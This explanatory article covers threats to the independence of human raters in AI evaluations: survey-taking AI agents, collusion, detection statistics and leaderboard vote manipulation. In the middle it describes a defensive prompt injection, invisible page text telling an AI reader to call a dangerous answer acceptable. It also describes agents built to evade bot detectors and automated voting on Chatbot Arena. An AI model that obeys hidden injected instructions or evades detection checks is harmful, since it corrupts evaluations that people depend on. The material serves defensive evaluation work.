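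Zhang and colleagues agree with Gordon and colleagues that Mechanical Turk is by far the worst platform and that Prolific is among the cleanest. Zhang and colleagues' rates are much higher, probably in part because the two studies count different things. Prolific's detector looks for an automated environment, while someone at home who pastes in text could fail one of the five tests without using an agent. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) read the figures as confirming that bots have significantly penetrated every major platform. That claim is too strong for Prolific, whose 6.0% rate was not statistically distinguishable from the rate among people tested in person.

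The tests caught every agent that ran by itself except one. They never caught an agent built by an expert who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. Zhang and colleagues think this is less alarming than it sounds, because the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while participants took 8.2 minutes and earned $1.

That protection disappears when the work pays well. Ten hours of cardiology rating is about 73 times as long as the survey. If the agent's cost rose in proportion, filling one slot would cost about $456. A cardiologist paid $150 an hour (an invented figure) would earn $1,500 for the same slot, so the agent would be profitable even before prices fell. It would still need advance knowledge of the tests, so organisers have good reason to keep them secret and change them often.

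Agents with a human helper are also harder to catch. When a person assisted Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, the five tests caught only two-thirds of its completed surveys, although Zhang and colleagues think a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. For an expert panel, an unsupervised agent is a less plausible risk than a rater who lets an agent read and score the answers but steps in when something looks like a test.

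### Raters who only click

Many of these methods require raters to write something, so they provide very little evidence about a cardiologist who only clicks "acceptable" or "unacceptable" 200 times. The classifier in the 2023 studies worked on summaries, and Zhang and colleagues' best single test measured how people typed. Prolific's separate check for chatbot use covers open-ended questions, where it looks at behaviour such as copying, pasting and switching tabs.

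Some checks can still detect an AI agent. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that Prolific's detector works on all types of question and that mouse tracking caught 94% of agents while passing 96% of people. People averaged 85 mouse movements per page, and most agents made between six and ten. Attention checks were worse at telling them apart, since agents passed 68% of the checks and people passed 86%. The mouse thresholds need adjusting for each survey, but that should be easier for a rating task, where 200 pages have the same layout. Westwood designed his agent to imitate human mouse movements, so mouse tracking may stop working. Zhang and colleagues also tested how respondents used a slider, which resembles many rating scales, but that test was not among the five that worked.

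None of this catches Weber if she photographs the screen, asks a chatbot on her phone and clicks the answer it gives, because the mouse movements are hers and the browser is an ordinary one. Disabling copy and paste might make her more likely to use her phone, and would remove one of the few signs the organisers could have recorded.

Organisers can partly solve this problem by changing the task. They could ask for a typed reason on a random tenth of the answers, which would give the typing tests something to measure. They could also adapt one of Zhang and colleagues' successful tests, which used transparent text on the page to instruct any agent reading it to choose an unlikely response. In the cardiology set, organisers could add invisible text to a few dummy answers, instructing a language model to call a plainly dangerous answer acceptable. A rater who pasted the whole answer into a chatbot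 might then return a verdict that no cardiologist would give. Passing this test would prove little, because a photograph wouldn't capture the hidden text and some models would ignore the instruction.

### Checks while the work is under way

Organisers can also check the person instead of the data, most simply by repeating the face match from enrolment at random moments. Five random checks will all miss an assistant who does half of Weber's work only about 3% of the time (0.5^5), but they will all miss one who does a tenth of it 59% of the time. The checks must require an immediate response, or the assistant can fetch Weber.

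Frequent checks create false alarms. With a check every 15 minutes, a ten-hour slot has 40 checks. At NIST's limit of one wrong rejection in 100, an honest rater would fail at least one check in about a third of slots (1 − 0.99^40, if the errors are independent), so a person should review any failed check. Face matching can detect a handover or a stand-in, but it can't show whether Weber is thinking about the answer or copying a verdict from her phone.

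A live explanation tests that more directly. An interviewer picks ten of the 200 ratings and asks Weber on a video call why she gave them. At five minutes each, this adds 50 minutes to ten hours of work, and the interviewer must know enough cardiology to ask good follow-up questions. An assistant without medical training would struggle to answer. But a cardiologist who had read the chatbot's reasoning could repeat it, and someone could have a model suggest replies during the call, as some job applicants have done. The interview should come soon after the ratings, because even an honest rater may forget her reasons.

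Supervised sessions give the best evidence. The three cardiologists could work in one room, on computers that the organisers control, with their phones outside and a supervisor to stop them from talking. At invented rates of $40 an hour for the supervisor and $150 for each cardiologist, ten hours of supervision would add $400, or about 9%, to the cardiologists' fees of $4,500, before travel and the cost of the room. That is affordable for an important evaluation, but supervision makes no sense for online workers who earn $2 for an eight-minute batch, and specialists in different cities may refuse to come.

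A cheaper option is to supervise only part of the work, for example by having each rater score 40 gold items under supervision and 40 similar ones at home. If Weber gets 70% right under supervision and a chatbot gets 90% right in her place at home, the difference would be statistically significant about six times in ten. The method would not detect a chatbot or human assistant that is as accurate as she is.

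All of these checks take away some of the raters' privacy. Tchernichovski and Jacoby favour video monitoring, eye tracking and biometric checks because a body in front of a camera is harder to imitate than typing. They acknowledge that these are forms of surveillance, and that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry are the most likely to refuse. Refusals matter less for a panel of three licensed cardiologists than for an evaluation that needs a wide range of opinions. Organisers should delete recordings of faces and screens once they have resolved any alarms, because thieves claimed to have taken files of this kind from Mercor.

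### Planting known cheats on a panel

Outsiders could settle much of the dispute without seeing Prolific's detector or Westwood's code. With a platform's consent and ethical approval, a university team could recruit a few hundred licensed professionals to enrol in the ordinary way and build up a normal history. The team would then secretly assign each person to one of four conditions: rating unaided, consulting a chatbot, handing the account to a colleague, or letting an agent do all the work. The platform would report whom it suspected, and the team would compare that list with the assignments. This would answer Rothschild and colleagues' objection, because the agents would have to avoid removal from a managed panel for months. It would also answer Westwood's, because the platform would not choose the cases or score its own results.

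CloudResearch has announced a contest that does part of this, offering $50,000 to anyone whose agent can evade detection. It plans to mix 500 people with 500 agent runs and have a team at MIT judge the result and publish the detection and false-alarm rates. *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026) adds that MIT assigns the identifiers and that neither side knows which respondents are agents. CloudResearch intends to repeat the contest every few months, which is sensible because agents improve quickly. If a detector flagged none of the 500 people, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would fall from 2.4% to 0.6%.

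But the contest tests agents that take surveys, not enrolled experts who misuse their own accounts. CloudResearch argues that an unclaimed prize would be strong public evidence that undetectable agents don't yet exist, but the evidence would be weaker than that, because someone with such an agent might prefer to keep using it. Variety among the agents matters more than the number of runs. A detector that caught all 59 different agents drawn at random from those in use would probably miss fewer than 5% of the kinds in use, and 500 runs of one agent could not show that.

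Once outsiders have measured a detector's errors, anyone can correct the share of accounts it flags:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of cheats caught − false-alarm rate)

For example, if a detector flags 6% of a panel, has a false-alarm rate of 2.4% and catches 90% of cheats, the true share of cheats is about 4.1%. If it catches only 30% of the raters who consult a chatbot on their phones, the same 6% implies a true share of about 13%. The planted raters should include many who use a chatbot discreetly and only click scores, because these raters give existing detectors the least evidence.

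## How much hidden dependence between raters changes a result

Supervised sessions, face checks and planted cheats all cost money, so organisers need to know how much less informative an evaluation is when its raters aren't independent. The difference can be tiny, or three raters can be no more informative than one, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated and how the organisers combine the ratings.

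### The effective number of raters

Suppose that n raters score each answer from 0 to 100 and the organisers average the scores. Each score contains an error, the gap between it and the score the answer deserves. The errors have the same variance, σ², and any two raters' errors have the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. To get the variance of the average error, we add n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divide by n²:

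variance = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For fully independent raters, this is just σ²/n. The effective number of raters is how many independent raters would give the same variance as the actual panel:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three raters with ρ = 0.5 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent raters. The standard error due to the raters is then about 1.41 (√2) times as large as with three independent raters. Hiring more people helps less and less because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so 100 raters with ρ = 0.5 still count as fewer than two.

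Adding more answers doesn't always help either. Korn and Welty find that about 1,000 ratings can give reproducible results if the designers divide them well between items and raters. But a lenient rater is lenient on every item. If three independent physicians vary in leniency as much as HealthBench's did (a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points), their average has a standard error of 3.8 points, however many answers they rate. If their leniency has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same person trained them, the standard error rises to 5.4 points.

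### What a majority vote loses

The cardiologists in the invented example mark answers acceptable or unacceptable, and the majority decides. If each is wrong about 20% of the answers and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

That is about 21 of the 200 answers. If one person fills slots A and B and gives the same verdict in both, that person decides every vote, so the error rate is 20%, or 40 answers. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) points out that the same thing happens when two different people agree to submit the same labels.

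The effective number of raters understates this damage. Slots A and B have a correlation of 1 and the other two pairs have a correlation of 0, so the average correlation is 1/3 and the formula gives 1.8 raters. That is correct for an average score, where slot C still has a third of the weight, but in a majority vote the panel is worth only one rater.

An effective number of raters therefore means little unless the organisers state what it measures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested panels of 32 language models on three sets of questions. The panels counted as about two raters based only on whether each model was right or wrong, 2.3 to 3.8 based on how closely the mix of labels matched the mix people had given, and 4.2 to 6.5 based on how varied the errors were.

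Partial dependence does less harm. In the next table, all three cardiologists copy the same chatbot on some answers and work independently on the rest. The chatbot is also wrong 20% of the time.

| Share of answers copied from the chatbot | Effective number of raters | Wrong majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 10.4% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 12.8% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 15.2% |
| All | 1.0 | 20.0% |

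Extra errors don't necessarily change the conclusion. Suppose that 90% of chatbot X's answers and 80% of chatbot Y's are really acceptable, and that raters are as likely to reject a good answer as to accept a bad one. Three independent raters would measure a gap of 7.9 percentage points between the chatbots on average. If one person filled two of the three slots, the gap would shrink to 6.0 points, but X would still tend to come out ahead.

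Errors that favour one side are more dangerous. The cardiologist who owns shares in the company accepts all 40 borderline answers, while a fair rater accepts half. If she fills one slot beside two fair and independent colleagues, the panel accepts 30 of the 40, which raises the chatbot's score by 5 points. If she fills two slots, the panel accepts all 40 and the score rises by 10 points, which could easily put the worse chatbot first.

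### Whether independence is worth its price

Organisers could tolerate occasional duplicates and hire more raters to compensate. If one of five slots is a duplicate, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, the same as with three independent raters. At the invented fee of $1,500 per slot, the two additional cardiologists would cost $3,000. Supervising the original three for ten hours would cost about $400, excluding travel and the room, so preventing duplicates is probably cheaper for expert panels. For crowd workers who earn $2 a batch, hiring extra raters is cheaper.

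This only works against a few duplicates. If every rater consults the same chatbot, the fourth and fifth add nothing.

Organisers also have to consider how likely a hidden duplicate is. If 5% of panels contain one, duplicates add only about one wrong verdict per 200 answers on average across all panels. A company that runs dozens of minor internal tests could reasonably accept that. But the low average is a poor reason to skip the checks on an evaluation that will decide whether patients use a chatbot, because nobody knows in advance whether that panel is one of the 5%.

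### How honest raters become dependent

Raters can be different people, try to do the work properly and still make the same errors.

| Source of dependence | Does the design intend it? | How errors spread |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chat channel | Usually not | One rater's opinion of a hard answer reaches the others |
| Seeing an earlier score | Only if the later rater is supposed to review it | The later rater starts from the earlier score |
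| Review until consensus | Yes | One rater gives way to another |
| Common training | Yes | Everyone learns the trainer's mistakes |
| The same chatbot | No, unless the organisers want to test people who use it | Everyone copies the same wrong verdict |

Slot independence rules out only unintended sources of dependence between raters, but the formula covers dependence from any source. If a trainer wrongly tells all three cardiologists that a missing warning never matters, their errors match even though the panel has slot independence. Organisers may accept this risk because, without training, each rater would apply the guide differently.

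Crowd workers have long talked to one another outside the marketplaces that recruit them. In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) paid 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers to complete a task in which they could report links to other workers. To add a link, a worker had to know the other person's chosen nickname, which made links hard to fabricate. Only 13.4% had at least one link, but 59.1% used online forums about the work, and nearly 90% of the links involved a forum.

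Those workers mostly discussed which tasks were worth doing, so a link doesn't show that two people shared answers. The 5,268 reported links are only about one for every 10,000 possible pairs, so three workers drawn at random would include a linked pair about 0.03% of the time. But links were more common between workers who did the task on the same day. Among linked workers who used one Reddit forum, the average chance of a link to another member was 4.9% if that member did the task on the same day and 0.5% if they did it on a different day. An organiser who accepts the first three applicants is therefore more likely to get people who know each other than one who draws names from a long list.

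University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common arrangement in which a language model scores an output and a person then corrects the score. It cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Seeing another human rater's score first could have a similar effect, particularly if that rater is senior.

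**Review until consensus.** For *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical knowledge for language models, 239 physicians checked the questions in this way. The procedure would be the same for rating outputs. One physician assessed each question against set criteria. A more senior group then inspected the assessments and returned any discrepancy to the first physician for revision until the two agreed. They disagreed in 8.7% of cases and settled all of them within two rounds.

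Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement between physicians. It is weak evidence, because the inspectors had already seen the assessments they were judging. They also don't report how often the junior physician was persuaded and how often the junior physician gave in. The process still makes sense for its purpose, which was to reject any question that might be flawed, because a second reader can catch mistakes without being independent.

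The researchers could also have measured agreement by having a second physician assess a random sample without seeing the first assessment. The review cost $42,304 for 1,869 sets of questions, or about $23 per set. At that rate, second assessments of 200 sets would have added at most about $4,500.

Asking each rater to use a different chatbot wouldn't restore independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent raters. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.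 The strongest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of those models are now old, but later work has found much the same. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different models helps a little, because they share fewer errors. The average correlation between errors was 0.24 for different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used to start training.

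People did better in Kohli's study, where ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This implies a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.17 between raters' errors. Kohli estimated these figures by drawing labels at random from everyone who had labelled an item, so they mostly reflect items that mislead many people rather than contact between particular raters. Even if raters never meet, n of them will therefore usually count as fewer than n independent raters. The estimate also treats every minority opinion as an error, even on ambiguous items, where that opinion may be reasonable.

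### Telling copying from accuracy

Kappa can't tell copying from accuracy, but shared wrong answers often can.

Suppose the cardiologists also choose each answer's main fault from five options, only one of which is correct. Raters A and B are each wrong on 20% of the 200 items. If they work independently, both will be wrong on about 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 8 items. If their errors are spread evenly over the four wrong options, they will choose the same wrong option on about a quarter of those 8 items, which gives about two identical errors. Twenty identical errors would need another explanation, because chance would produce that many less than once in a trillion times.

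The next table compares these raters with two better ones and with a pair in which B copies half of A's choices.

| Raters | Identical choices | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 80% right | 130 | 2 |
| Independent, each 91% right | 166 | 0.4 |
| Each 80% right, and B copies A on half the items | 165 | 21 |

Overall agreement is almost the same in the last two rows, so it doesn't distinguish the excellent pair from the copying pair, but the identical errors clearly do.

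However, this calculation assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting and all items are equally hard. Suppose instead that 100 of the items are easy enough for everyone to get right, and that on each of the other 100, each rater has a 40% chance of choosing the same tempting wrong option. Each rater is still wrong on 20% of all items, but two honest raters will make about 16 identical errors. The standard deviation is 3.7, so 20 identical errors would not be unusual.

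Hidden dependence is a realistic worry. In Kohli's study, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. None of the models had copied another. About half of the mistaken labels on those items were "contradiction".

Exam boards face the same difficulty when two candidates hand in similar papers. To detect copying, they use statistics, such as those developed by the psychometrician James Wollack, that compare the number of matching answers with the number expected from how often candidates of similar ability choose each option. A shared mistake therefore counts for more when few other candidates make it. To use this method on a panel of three raters, the organisers would first have to give the same items to a few dozen other raters for comparison, and they would need to know the correct answers.

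Items with two choices provide less information because two raters who are both wrong must give the same answer. In the cardiology example, about eight of the 200 shared verdicts would be identical errors even if nobody copied and no item was tempting. Asking for a written reason helps because two people are unlikely to invent the same odd argument. However, raters who used the same chatbot might well submit similar reasons.

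Many ratings have no correct answer, as when people score how much they like a product. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studied 123 people who had rated products from 1 to 10 for an online retailer. Afterwards, 36 admitted colluding, in groups of 2 to 11. They did not care about the result and only wanted to be paid without doing the work. Group members copied scores but changed them slightly, presumably to avoid detection.

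In one example, two independent raters gave a product 2 and 3, while three colluders each gave it 5. The average is 4.0, but counting the colluders as one rater lowers it to 3.3. The colluders raised the average by accident, because the person they copied happened to like the product.

To find such groups, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues subtracted each product's average score and looked for pairs of raters whose remaining scores rose and fell together. They acknowledge that two people could look like colluders because they have very similar tastes or, on items with a correct answer, because they are both right. Song and colleagues deal with the second problem by estimating each worker's accuracy and each pair's chance of collusion at the same time. Their model can also handle people who copy only some answers, but it assumes that colluders always submit the same label when they collude.

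None of these methods proves misconduct by itself. An organiser who finds 20 unexpected identical errors between two raters has good reason to check their devices and login times, or ask them both to explain their choices, before withholding pay.

### Bad votes in a public ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. One duplicate voter among thousands is harmless, so the share of bad votes matters more.

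Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used 55,000 real votes to test how altered votes change model rankings. When they replaced 10% with random votes, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed where it was. When they made 10% of the votes favour a chosen model, one model rose from 21st to 17th and another from 36th to 29th.

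Random votes added noise, which moved models in both directions, while coordinated votes pushed their target up the ranking. The exact number of places moved matters less than this difference, because the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, and a model with few votes is easier to move. Zhao and colleagues also could not estimate how many real visitors vote carelessly or dishonestly.

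Hiding the models' names on Chatbot Arena offers little protection against a model's own developer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple test, based on the probability that the model would produce each word, identified the model's answers at least 91% of the time. In October 2024, the researchers also sent 100 automated questions to the live site and successfully submitted votes, all of them ties to avoid distorting the ranking. According to the paper, voter authentication and rate limits can reduce the risk. The researchers were working with Chatbot Arena on defences, so the site may now be harder to manipulate.

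Removing voters who disagree with everyone else would not solve the problem, because it would also exclude honest people. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to compare answers to open-ended questions and still found very low agreement. Someone trying to manipulate the ranking could also avoid removal by asking only questions on which reasonable people disagree.

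### Keeping the ratings separate

Organisers can make dependence less likely by recruiting for each slot through a different route, such as a marketplace for slot A, a hospital for slot B and a medical society for slot C. The cardiologists would then share no project channel, and no single recruiter could choose the whole panel. One cardiologist could still enrol through two of these routes, so somebody has to check that the three accepted raters are different people.

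Rotating the raters limits the damage that a colluding pair can do. If the organisers have ten cardiologists and assign three at random to each answer, a given pair will work together on about 13 of the 200 answers and can decide only those. But rotation makes collusion harder to detect, because 13 shared answers are far too few to reveal copying through identical errors. It also requires more specialists than some fields can supply.

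Sealing the scores protects them from discussion. The system locks every rater's score before any of them can see the others' scores and talk. The organisers publish the scores from before and after the discussion, so readers can see who changed their mind. This keeps the benefits of discussion. According to the University of New Hampshire article, people refine their criteria as they grade, and a conversation may reveal that one rater has misread the guide. But sealing can't stop two raters from talking privately beforehand.

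Organisers should also release every rating with a code for the rater who gave it. The codes needn't reveal the raters' names. *Deep Academic Survey* released its ratings this way, so readers can see that two of its evaluators nearly always gave the same rankings. Majority verdicts alone would have hidden this.

### What data would show how common the problem is

Nobody can yet reliably estimate ρ for expert panels that rate AI systems. The estimates above come from language models and from people who labelled pairs of sentences. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' count of 36 colluders out of 123 can't be used to estimate ρ for these panels either, because their dataset came disproportionately from surveys with known collusion.

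Auditors could start by checking for duplicate raters. They would choose published evaluations at random, get the organisers' permission to contact the raters and confirm that a different person filled each slot. If they found no duplicates in 100 panels, the true share of panels with duplicates could still be as high as 3%. Even that limit would be a large improvement on the invented 5% used here.

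To measure influence between distinct raters, researchers could recruit 60 cardiologists and divide them into 20 panels. Half of the panels would share a chat channel, and the others would have no contact. All would rate the same 200 answers, some with planted errors, so misleading answers would affect both groups equally. The study could probably detect a difference of about 0.05 in the average correlation between raters, but it would cost $90,000 at $1,500 per rater.

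Rater marketplaces could do a cheaper version with records they already hold, which show how their raters answered many gold items and who shared a project channel. They could compare how strongly errors on the same items correlate between raters who shared a channel and between raters who didn't. If the correlation is 0.1 in both groups, three raters count as 2.5 independent ones either way, and separate recruitment isn't worth much. If sharing a channel raises the correlation to 0.3, three raters who shared one count as only 1.9, and organisers have a good reason to pay for separate recruitment.
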